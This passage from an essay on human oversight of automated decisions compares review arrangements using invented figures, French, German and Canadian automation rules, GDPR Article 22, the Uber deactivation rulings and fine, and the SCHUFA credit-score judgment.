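The agency needs to know both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct results, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The rate of disagreement with the software is a poor substitute. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, for example, most of the 67 changes were mistakes, which a count of the changes alone would not show. The Colorado trial shows that a benefits office can run such tests on real past cases with blind assessment, though the trial needed eight adjudicators and six quality reviewers.

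Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the software's developer and the employer using it may define fairness differently. It concludes that expert testimony is for now the only viable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. Under the "unless" clause in the savings rule, a test could show whether the reviewer considered the claimant's reasons, but two careful reviewers might still reach different lawful results. A test can also contain the agency's own misreading of the law, as the Australian employment department's software tests did.

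Green accepts much of this reply. He does not want to remove people or ban all algorithms, and he thinks software can handle decisions that need little discretion if it has passed rigorous public evaluation. He wants an agency to justify each important system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. But he does not think good test results settle the matter. In his view, police facial recognition would be unjust even with perfect reviewers, and the reviewers' success would make the technology harder to oppose.

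### Prior and later review with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5 percent, or 5,000, wrong. If reviewers check every case before it takes effect and catch 60 percent of the errors, they stop 3,000. If the office relies on appeals instead and 10 percent of the people wronged appeal, it can correct at most 500 errors, and only after they have taken effect. If reviewers check only a selected tenth of the cases, and that tenth contains half of the errors, they see 2,500 errors and, at the same 60 percent rate, stop 1,500.

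| Arrangement | Files checked before effect | Errors stopped before effect | Errors corrected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, 60% catch rate | 100,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| A selected tenth, 60% catch rate | 10,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Appeals only | 0 | 0 | At most 500 |
| Every case, catch rate zero | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewing only the selected cases stops half as many errors as reviewing every case, for a tenth of the work. This result depends on a good selection rule, because a random tenth would contain only 500 errors, of which the reviewers would stop 300. Some American food-assistance programmes are trying targeted checks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) cites an article in which Sarah Esty and Eric Giannella call "data-driven preauthorization reviews" a promising practice.

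An office can also combine prior review with appeals. If 10 percent of the people affected by the remaining errors appealed, their appeals would correct up to 350 of the 3,500 errors left after selected review, or up to 200 of the 2,000 left after full review.

Reviewers who apply the same faulty rule as the software catch none of the errors it causes, even if they check all 100,000 files, as with a Robodebt reviewer who confirms that the averaging is correct. Appeals could still correct up to 500 errors if the tribunal applies the law instead of the office's rule. In practice, the errors may have mixed causes. If the faulty rule causes 4,000 of them and bad data causes the other 1,000, reviewers who catch 60 percent of the bad-data errors stop 600. Correcting the rule prevents the other 4,000 without any file review.

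Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. Under full review, they see 95,000 correct decisions, and wrongly overriding about 3.2 percent of them (3,000/95,000) would create as many errors as the reviewers stop. Under selected review, they see only 7,500 correct decisions, and the false override rate would have to reach 20 percent (1,500/7,500) to do the same. If the reviewers are hasty, checking fewer cases may therefore produce more correct decisions overall.

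Full review also delays every correct decision. If each file waits seven days, the total delay for the 95,000 correct decisions is 665,000 days, or about 222 days for each error stopped. The total delay would be the same if reviewers caught no errors. Under selected review, it is 52,500 days, or 35 days for each error stopped.

The effect of the delay depends on the decision. A claimant waiting for a first payment may have no money for food during the extra week. If the decision would end a payment, the office has to keep paying the claimant for that week. An office with 20,000 decisions against claimants and 80,000 in their favour could hold only the 20,000 for review and let the others take effect at once. It would then miss people whom the software had awarded too little.

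## When officials may automate: the rules in France, Germany and Canada

In the invented example of 100,000 decisions, an office that reviewed a well-chosen tenth of its files stopped half as many errors as one that reviewed them all. German tax offices choose returns for review similarly, under rules that parliament wrote into law. France instead requires agencies to disclose the algorithm, and Canada requires federal departments to grade each system by the harm it could do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's limit on automated decisions, also applies in France and Germany.

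### France: disclosure as a condition

In 2014, an applicant asked the French tax administration for the source code of the program that calculates income tax. The administration refused, although French law had long given the public a right to see administrative documents. In January 2015, the commission that gives opinions on such requests concluded that source code was an administrative document. The tax administration continued to withhold the code until a Paris administrative court ruled against it in March 2016. It published the code the following month.

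The administration published the code containing the tax formulas but, for security reasons, withheld the part of the program that runs them several times. Denis Merigoux and colleagues, who also developed Catala, had to reconstruct that part before their system Mlang could reproduce the official results. A lawyer could use the published formulas to check how the program treated one deduction, but not to work out what every household owed.

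Parliament created general duties in the Law for a Digital Republic of October 2016. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, describes two of them. If an agency bases an individual decision on an algorithm, the decision has to carry an explicit statement to that effect. Agencies also have to publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use for such decisions, although bodies with fewer than 50 staff are exempt. The third duty is to explain the algorithm to the affected person on request. A decree lists what the explanation has to cover:

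- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it used and where they came from;
- its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to this person;
- the operations it carried out.

Unlike published code, this explanation can show a claimant that the program used a stranger's account for her. But she has to ask.

The 2016 duties cover decision support as well as automated decisions. In 2018, parliament added stricter conditions for administrative decisions that an algorithm makes alone. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale lists the safeguards: a notice to the person, a ban on using sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, and a right to appeal. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision that omits this notice has been void.

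That is a severe sanction for leaving out a sentence, but an agency can avoid it by having an employee approve the software's output, even if that employee is the kind Green warns about, who approves everything. The agency must still give the person the statement, but leaving it out does not automatically make the decision void. Even a successful challenge may achieve little, because the agency can issue the same refusal again with the statement included.

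### What the Constitutional Council decided

A group of senators challenged the 2018 law before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), the court that reviews French statutes before they take effect. They argued that agencies would give up their power to assess individual situations, and that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, an agency would no longer know which rule it had applied. The Council's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but interpreted it in ways that limit what agencies can do.

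The Council accepted that an agency may assess someone's situation by algorithm alone if it has fixed the rules and criteria in advance. The law did not allow agencies to apply any rules other than the law in force. France therefore does not ban the automation of discretion outright. An agency could decide beforehand that injury compensation always makes it unreasonable to end support, and code that rule. But a program that left out the "unless" clause entirely would apply a different rule from the statute, which the Council's reasoning does not permit.

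The Council held that the agency can't rely on the algorithm alone when someone asks it to reconsider a decision. So French law guarantees human review, but only after the decision and on request. If the person then challenges the result in court, the court can require the agency to disclose how the algorithm works.

The Council also addressed official secrets, some of which are exempt from disclosure, including information that would help people evade investigations. If an agency can't explain how an algorithm works without revealing such a secret, it may not base a decision solely on that algorithm. This rule is sensible because it requires an agency that needs secrecy to involve a person in the decision.

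The Council's ruling on self-revising algorithms came from a clause about explanations. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) had proposed that agencies must control an algorithm well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in intelligible form, how they applied it in that person's case. The Council concluded that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision if it can change its own rules without the agency's control and approval. An agency therefore can't rely solely on a model that learns from each day's decisions and uses its new weights the next morning. It can do so with a model that its staff retrain every three months, as long as someone checks and approves each version.

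The French Parliament exempted universities, which may use algorithms to help rank applicants, from the disclosure duties. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses a challenge to this exception by the students' union UNEF. The Conseil accepted that universities could keep their selection panels' deliberations confidential, partly because a panel has to assess each application and can't leave the decision to an algorithm. But it required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to indicate how far it had used an algorithm. That is too late to help that year's applicants prepare, though a rejected applicant can still use the criteria in a challenge.

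### Compliance in France

French agencies comply unevenly with these duties, and the law gives them little reason to do better. It sets no specific penalty for failing to publish the rules online. Someone who gets a letter without the statement also can't tell whether an algorithm was involved, so they are unlikely to know they have grounds to complain.

Some agencies have disclosed as little as they could. In 2016, the education ministry sent a paper printout to a pupils' association that had requested the code of the university admissions program. In 2023, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net analysed the program that selects families for benefit checks, but had only old versions. The national family benefits fund had withheld the current one, arguing that people could use it to avoid being caught. These two cases don't show what share of agencies comply, but both requesters were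 organised groups, and a single claimant would have had less chance of obtaining the code.

### Germany: no discretion, and a route to an official

German law relies less on disclosure and more on limiting what software may decide. Since 2017, section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, the federal Administrative Procedure Act, has let authorities issue fully automated decisions, provided that a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion is freedom to choose the result, while a margin of assessment is freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met. An examiner marking an oral exam has a margin of assessment, because a court will check for unfair procedure or irrelevant considerations but will not mark the exam again.

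A vague word in a statute does not by itself give officials such a margin of judgement. German courts generally decide for themselves whether a case is one of "particular hardship", so officials have no margin there. Section 35a would therefore not necessarily bar software from applying a clause reading "unless this would cause particular hardship". It does bar software from applying the "unless" clause in the savings rule, which gives the office a choice, although the two clauses are equally hard to code.

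A department needs legal permission to automate, so it can't start on its own initiative. One such permission, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters automate notices about the fee that households pay for public broadcasting. It repeats the ban on automating decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment.

When an authority uses automation, the German Act allows it to skip the hearing that normally comes before an adverse decision and, in some cases, to leave out the reasons. To compensate, the authority must consider significant facts that a person supplies and the automated procedure would have missed. Machert examines the exceptions for hearings and reasons in a dissertation on fully automated procedures. They were easier to justify when automation meant printing thousands of similar letters after officials had made the decisions.

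### A tax return on its way to assessment

German tax offices follow separate rules on automation, set out in the Fiscal Code. Suppose an employee files her return online and claims 2,900 euros for travel and equipment. Her employer has already reported her wages, and her health insurer has reported her contributions. The Fiscal Code treats the figures they reported as her own statements unless she enters different ones.

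The tax office may assess her tax entirely by software, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The Code allows for four routes by which her return can reach one:

1. **Risk rules.** A "risk management system" compares the return with its criteria, and an official has to check whatever it flags. If it flags only the travel costs, the official need not check the rest.
2. **Chance.** The system has to pick enough returns at random for officials to examine in full.
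3. **An official's choice.** Officials must be able to select a return for full examination themselves.
4. **The taxpayer's note.** The return has to include a field for anything that the taxpayer thinks an official should look at. If she writes there, an official has to deal with it.

If none of these applies, the program calculates the tax and issues the assessment. Under the Fiscal Code, the authority's decision counts as complete once the processing ends, which solves the same problem as the Australian provision on deemed decisions. The employee can object within a month.

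Random selection lets the office find errors that its risk rules miss. Suppose the rules flag 10,000 of 100,000 returns. The office draws 1,000 of the other 90,000 at random, and officials find the wrong tax in 30 of them. That 3 percent rate suggests that about 2,700 of the unflagged returns have errors. If most of the 30 involve rental income, the office can write a rule for it. An office that examined only flagged returns would miss these errors and might overrate its rules. The estimate will be somewhat low, because officials also overlook errors in the returns they examine.

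The note lets the affected person start the review before there is any decision to appeal. She does not have to prove that her case is unusual, only to think that an official should look at it. This works well in tax because she is filling in a form anyway. In Michigan, by contrast, the accusations of fraud went to people who had stopped dealing with the agency and often never saw the questionnaire. The field also doesn't help a taxpayer who hasn't noticed that her employer reported the wrong wages. She will write nothing, and the wrong figure will count as her own statement.

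### Why the risk criteria are secret

The Fiscal Code forbids the tax authorities from publishing details of the risk management system if doing so could endanger equal and lawful taxation. If taxpayers knew, for example, that the system never questions travel costs below 1,500 euros, some would claim just under that amount even if they had spent less.

The secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the criteria single out some group unfairly or ignore an obvious kind of evasion. But the authorities keep secret only how they select returns, not how they calculate the tax. The employee can work out what she owes from the published law, and if the system flags her return, she faces a delay and some questions. The case for secrecy would be much weaker if a flag stopped her refund or raised her tax.

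The same distinction helps reconcile the German system with the French Council's ruling on secrets. The secret part of the German system does not determine anyone's tax, so an agency could probably use a similar system in France as long as it disclosed the tax calculation.

### Canada: four levels of impact

Canada's rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal policy rather than a statute. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration. Departments have had to comply with the directive since April 2020. A department that breaks it faces measures from the Treasury Board, whereas in France the decision itself can be void.

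Before using a system, a department has to answer a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the version of May 2026, 65 questions about risk can add up to 169 points, and another 41 questions award up to 77 points for safeguards such as consultation, data checks and appeals. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points, the tool deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level:

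| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse | A person must |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person must |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes the rule for the two upper levels from the 2023 version of the directive, which the government amended on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule and required people at those levels to review the software's output for "accuracy and appropriateness". It would also let people override decisions at the lower levels, and departments would record every override and use the record to find faults. According to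 *SCITUS* (2026), departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply.

Other duties increase with the level. At Levels II and III, at least one outside expert must review the system, and at Level IV at least two. The department head must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV one. In the draft, anyone refused a benefit at Level II or above receives an explanation of the main factors and of how officers used the software's output.

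### How the score can miss a serious decision

The score determines whether a person must decide each case, and safeguards can lower it enough to remove that requirement. Suppose a system gets 95 risk points, or 56 percent, which puts it at Level III, where a person has to decide. If the department then earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, the score falls to 80.75, or 48 percent, and the software may decide alone. Some safeguards reduce the risk of error. But audit trails and consultations don't make a refusal less harmful to the person refused, so it is questionable whether they should count towards removing the human decision.

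Questions about the decision and its impact on people also carry surprisingly little weight. They account for 60 of the 169 points, while questions about data account for 55. A system with the worst possible answers on decision and impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 36 percent and reach only Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows how far simple data and a simple algorithm can offset a serious effect. Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, although choosing the highest would be more cautious.

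Systems outside the directive do not receive a score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, so the directive does not cover tax assessments, which are central in France and Germany. The directive also excludes national security systems and systems from before April 2020 that no department has significantly modified.

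The directive covers software that replaces or assists human judgement. Its most important exclusion for coded rules is software that only performs calculations or applies straightforward criteria from a statute, such as a minimum age of 18. This saves departments from assessing every calculator. But programmers in Colorado coded hundreds of wrong rules when they were supposed to be applying the state's criteria, and the bankruptcy experiment showed how easily people get a clear rule wrong. Robodebt's averaging is better seen as replacing an officer's judgement about when someone had worked, but a department might have described it as a calculation, and the department would have been the first to decide whether the directive applied.

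### What a published assessment shows

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for visitor visas from abroad. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the system's assessment and the outside expert review. The system is at Level II, so the directive would allow software to make the decisions alone. The department involves officers more than the directive requires. The software can find an applicant eligible, but an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible on other grounds, such as security, and only officers can refuse an application.

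This is another form of selected review before effect, in which the software settles some favourable findings and people handle everything else. The department also withholds the sorting rules and the system's analysis from officers to try to prevent automation bias. An officer asked to judge someone's eligibility could still guess that the software had not approved it.

The expert reviewers from the National Research Council suggested trying more complex models. The department kept a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions, because it was easier to explain. The assessment reports bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but repeatedly notes that the documents are not public. It also rates the effect on applicants' rights as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation, so readers can see the answers but seldom the reasons for them.

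Even when an officer refuses a visa, the applicant may not get a useful explanation and may have to ask strangers what the decision means. Das and colleagues collected Reddit posts from applicants, including one about a traveller with a layover of about four hours in Canada. An officer had refused him a transit visa because his finances were insufficient for the trip, although he had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. His friend asked, "Is this not enough?" The posts are not a representative sample, and only about 5 percent concerned visitor visas. Lawyers have also criticised officers for using standard refusal texts and summaries of files from a spreadsheet tool called Chinook.

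The employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the federal police have also completed assessments, according to Kaye (2024) in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. The results are meant to be on the government's open data portal, and Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that some of them are there.

The register that the government published in November 2025 is not enough to determine how many are missing. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems in the register, from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. Most are internal tools, many of which the directive does not cover. The entries describe what the software does but rarely what discretion or training its users have, so a reader often can't tell whether a person makes the decision. A second version of the register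 is due by the end of 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026).

### One refusal in three countries

Suppose a woman applies for support under the savings rule. She has 17,000 in the bank, including 6,000 in compensation for an injury, and the office's software would reject her application.

In France, the refusal could take effect before anyone had opened her file. The letter would have to state that an algorithm had made the decision. If she asked for an explanation, she would learn that the program had only compared 17,000 with 16,000, which would give her a strong argument that nobody had applied the "unless" clause. If she appealed, an official would have to consider her case. The origin of the 6,000 may count as health data, and the ban on sensitive data would then prevent the program from deciding alone if it used this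 information. A program that ignored the origin could still decide alone, but it would miss the best reason for supporting her.

In Germany, her application would come under the Social Code, not section 35a. The Code allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A clause that gives the office a choice is presumably such a reason, so an official should decide before any refusal takes effect. But the office first has to recognise that it has a choice, which the Australian agencies failed to do. The office also has to consider significant facts she provides that the program would miss, such as a note about her injury.

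Most welfare in Canada is provincial, so this example assumes a federal benefit. The directive would not cover the 16,000 limit alone, because it is a straightforward criterion, but it would cover the judgement about unreasonableness. If the programmers had dropped the "unless" clause, the department might conclude that its program involved no judgement and needed no assessment. If the department did assess the program, the result would depend on the score. At Level III, an officer would decide before the refusal took effect, while at Level II the software could refuse her and she would receive an explanation.

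| | France | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can learn how the rule works | The applicant on request; everyone, if the agency publishes it | Everyone can read the statute, but there is no general duty to publish the code | Everyone gets a general description; the applicant gets the main factors from Level II upwards |
| When a person first has to see her file | When she appeals | Before the refusal, because the office has a choice | Before the refusal at Levels III and IV; otherwise when she seeks review |
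| How the protection can fail | She doesn't ask or appeal | The office overlooks its discretion | The department scores the system too low or thinks the directive doesn't apply |

For her, the German arrangement is the best of the three if it works, since she may never lose the support. French disclosure can help claimants as a whole, because anyone who obtains the coded rule and finds that the clause is missing has found the error in everybody's case. A German official who helps her because of her note may leave the program as it is.

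### Does the ban discourage discretion?

A ban on automating discretionary decisions may lead lawmakers to remove the discretion. Suppose 20,000 applicants a year exceed the savings limit, and an official needs half an hour to consider each under the "unless" clause. This takes 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time officials. To save their salaries, a ministry could ask parliament to delete the clause. If parliament agrees, the software would be allowed to refuse all 20,000.

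There is evidence that the wish to automate influences legislation. Since 2018, Danish ministries have had to assess whether their bills are "digital-ready", and the official principles favour objective criteria where possible so that authorities can process cases automatically. Diver adds that the design of drafting software may affect the wording of laws written with it. But neither point shows that a ban like section 35a increases the pressure to write laws that suit automation. The Danish principles are a response to the benefits of automation, which exist with or without a ban.

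Lawmakers had other reasons to prefer fixed rules long before software could decide cases. For decades, German employees have been able to deduct a flat amount for work expenses without collecting receipts, which suits many of them as well as the tax office. Lawmakers can also allow automation of ordinary cases while keeping an exception. German broadcasters may use software to issue ordinary broadcasting fee notices, but households can still apply for relief in cases of particular hardship.

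Without a ban, officials may have discretion under the statute but lose it in practice, as happened when the Australian software went on cancelling payments after "must" had become "may" in the law. If a ministry has to ask parliament to delete the "unless" clause, members can object and the public can see what is changing. This is a good reason to keep the ban, even if it encourages some ministries to ask for the deletion.

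The ministry can also save most of the work while keeping the exception. If another 80,000 applicants are below the limit, the office has no choice to make about their savings, and software can approve those who meet the other conditions. Officials then see only the 20,000 applicants the office might refuse, much as they do with Canadian visitor visas. Keeping the exception costs the salaries of the six officials, and parliament can decide openly whether it is worth that expense.

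## European law on human decisions: Uber, credit scores and passenger screening

The French and German rules on automated decisions must fit within Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 binds companies as well as public bodies, so it also covers rules that companies set themselves, such as a bank's minimum credit score or the customer rating below which Uber stops giving a driver work. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing human behaviour.

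### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) of the GDPR (Chapter III, "Rights of the data subject") protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". The article does not cover software that only supports a decision, as long as a person makes a real choice. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU privacy regulators, adopted guidelines that require the person's involvement to be meaningful, to stop companies from avoiding the article by adding an employee who approves everything.

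The decision must also have a legal or "similarly significant" effect. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define, but the GDPR's introductory notes give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment without any human intervention. Software that only picks which advertisement someone sees usually has neither effect.

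The second paragraph allows automated decisions in three situations, and the third sets minimum safeguards for two of them:

| What allows the automated decision | Example | Safeguards that Article 22 requires |
|---|---|---|
| It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract | A lender answers thousands of online applications | At least human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a way to contest the decision |
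| EU or national law authorises it | A German tax assessment | "Suitable measures", which the authorising law lays down |
| The person has explicitly consented | A customer agrees to an instant decision on insurance | The same as for a contract |

Even where one of these exceptions applies, the fourth paragraph allows the software to use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

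Under the savings rule, a program that ends someone's support by itself clearly falls within the first paragraph. The office has no contract with the claimant, and it can hardly rely on consent, because someone who needs the money isn't free to refuse. It therefore needs a law that authorises the automation. The safeguards depend on that law, which is why France can offer a human review on appeal while Germany does not let software make discretionary decisions.

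Article 22 is worded as a right, which could mean that it protects only people who invoke it. The Working Party instead read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, and the EU's Court of Justice has since agreed. The difference matters in practice because nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, according to a Dutch Data Protection Authority survey reported by PPC Land, a trade news site.

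### Human intervention after the effect

Under Article 22, a person has to make the decision unless an exception applies, so the human check comes before the decision takes effect. If an exception applies, the software may decide alone, and the article sets no deadline for a person to become involved. The right to "contest the decision" suggests that this may happen only after the software has decided.

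Suppose a lender's program refuses a mortgage application on Friday because it has matched the applicant to someone else with the same name. She asks for human intervention, and on Wednesday an employee corrects the mistake and approves the loan. But the seller accepted another offer on Monday, so she has lost the house. The lender may still have complied fully with Article 22 if automated decisions were necessary for its contracts.

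The safeguards can be weaker still where a law authorises the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* states that suitable safeguards "may include" a right to human intervention. That is correct for decisions authorised by law, but Article 22(3) of the GDPR makes this right compulsory for decisions based on a contract or consent.

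Much therefore depends on how easily a company can call automation "necessary" for its contracts. The Working Party read the word narrowly and expected companies to consider less intrusive methods first. On that reading, a lender that receives thousands of applications an hour has a better argument than one that receives ten a day, whose staff could read them all.

### Three deactivations and an interview

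For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer must do more than sign off on a decision. According to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the law firm Hunton's summary of the 2017 draft, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, adds that the reviewer must actually use this power. The Dutch Data Protection Authority took a similar position in draft guidance in March 2025.

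But a reviewer can use the power properly and still agree with the software, so approval alone doesn't show whether anyone considered the case. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide what other evidence could show this, after four Uber drivers challenged the permanent loss of their accounts over alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account by another law firm, BDK Advokati, describes the procedure Uber claimed to follow. Software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's output.

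Formally, this was human review before the decisions took effect, but Uber didn't explain to the court how its employees had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers. There was also no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The court held that the three decisions were solely automated and violated Article 22. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which summarises a ruling by the same court on the same day, reports that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

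The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview is good evidence because it can produce facts that the software lacks, such as that the police had closed the road when a driver is accused of taking a detour. It isn't conclusive, because the interviewer may have no power to change the outcome. A careful reviewer might also clear a driver from the file without speaking to him. More generally, a company needs records of what its reviewers did in each case, because a protocol shows only what they were supposed to do.

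The same three drivers had received messages accusing them of fraud without specific details. Uber's privacy notice stated that the company used automated decisions to deactivate users, but it contained nothing about any individual driver's case. When the drivers asked how the decisions worked, Uber refused to explain, arguing that the answer would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its checks. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that Uber did not comply, and that in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 for each further day.

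### The fine of 824.99 million euros

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026, it announced a fine of 824.99 million euros for events between 2018 and 2022.

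The rules at issue were Uber's own. No law defined an unnecessary detour or set a minimum customer rating for drivers, and Uber could change either standard when it liked. An expert could have compared Robodebt's averaging with the Social Security Act, but an outsider had no public text to compare with Uber's program. Article 22 fills part of this gap by regulating who makes the decision, but it leaves the content of the rule to the company.

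CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) distinguishes temporary from permanent deactivations. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, adds examples of suspected fraud and Uber's replies.

| What the software detected | What happened to the account, according to the Dutch authority | Uber's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them | Temporary deactivation | Such suspensions were usually brief |
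| Low customer ratings | Temporary deactivation | The policies ended years ago |
| Persistently low customer ratings | Permanent deactivation | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

According to the regulators, no one took part in these decisions. Their finding is therefore simpler than the Amsterdam court's, which had to decide whether two employees had contributed anything useful. The regulators' finding also covers temporary suspensions, because a driver who can't accept trips loses income from the first day. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first.

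The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, an analysis by the compliance company Kaamel, cites a report that Uber's reasons were not detailed enough for drivers to understand or challenge a deactivation. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release from PersonalData.IO, describes deactivation without any warning or opportunity to appeal. PersonalData.IO is a Swiss association that campaigns on the drivers' side and helped them obtain their data, but Verdier also emphasised how suddenly drivers had lost their income.

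Uber called the fine disproportionate. In a statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers now had human reviews and a chance to appeal. The dispute about permanent deactivations is factual, and press accounts of Uber's position differ. According to Reuters, Uber says it never automated them, but according to DutchNews.nl (2026), Uber says it no longer does so, which leaves open whether it once did.

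Uber also pointed out that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about 6.5 million euros per driver, but this overstates the amount because the 126 come from one year out of five and don't include anyone suspended on suspicion of fraud. The Dutch authority has not published the total number of drivers affected. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. The fine was a little under half the legal maximum, which is 4 percent of turnover, or 1.78 billion euros.

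Uber has a better argument for immediate suspension in cases of suspected fraud, since a driver who is cheating can go on cheating while a reviewer reads the file. Let p be the share of suspected drivers who really are cheating, F the amount that each of them takes from passengers in a day, and E an honest driver's daily earnings. Suspending all of them at once does less harm than waiting if

p × F > (1 − p) × E.

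If F is 50 euros and E is 150 (both invented figures), p has to be above 75 percent (150/200) to justify immediate suspension. Immediate suspension is harder to justify if a reviewer can look at a case within an hour, because waiting then costs passengers only about 2 euros for each cheating driver (50/24). Article 22 doesn't involve this calculation, but a company that wants to suspend people before anyone has checked should at least know its own p.

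This reasoning doesn't apply to low ratings, because poor reviews are seldom an emergency. Uber could have had someone consider the case before removing the driver. That person would have needed to be free to depart from the threshold, for instance if passengers had marked the driver down because of his accent. A reviewer who could only confirm that a rating of 4.2 was below the 4.5 threshold would have been as useless as one who only checked the division in a Robodebt file.

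The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published on 8 October 2026, reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has made a final decision. The appeal could well change the outcome. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 percent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled or were still in dispute. Uber is also contesting the Dutch authority's earlier fines of 10 million and 290 million euros, which arose from complaints by the same group of drivers. The new fine does not compensate drivers, and PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

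The authority didn't say in its announcement whether Uber relied on an exception, such as necessity for its contracts with drivers. If it did, the court may have to decide whether it is necessary for software to suspend people before a person reviews the case, or just cheaper.

### When a score is already the decision

Uber made the rule, ran the software and closed the account. In lending, different companies often handle these steps, and each can say the other made the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency.

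SCHUFA uses personal data to calculate how likely someone is to repay a debt and sells the score to lenders and other businesses. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The company described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it made no decisions because its customers decided whom to accept. The lender could not have explained the score either, since it had received only the result.

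The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case said that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, only the bank would owe the applicant an explanation, and it would not know how the score worked. The Court's reading puts the duty on the credit agency, which has that information.

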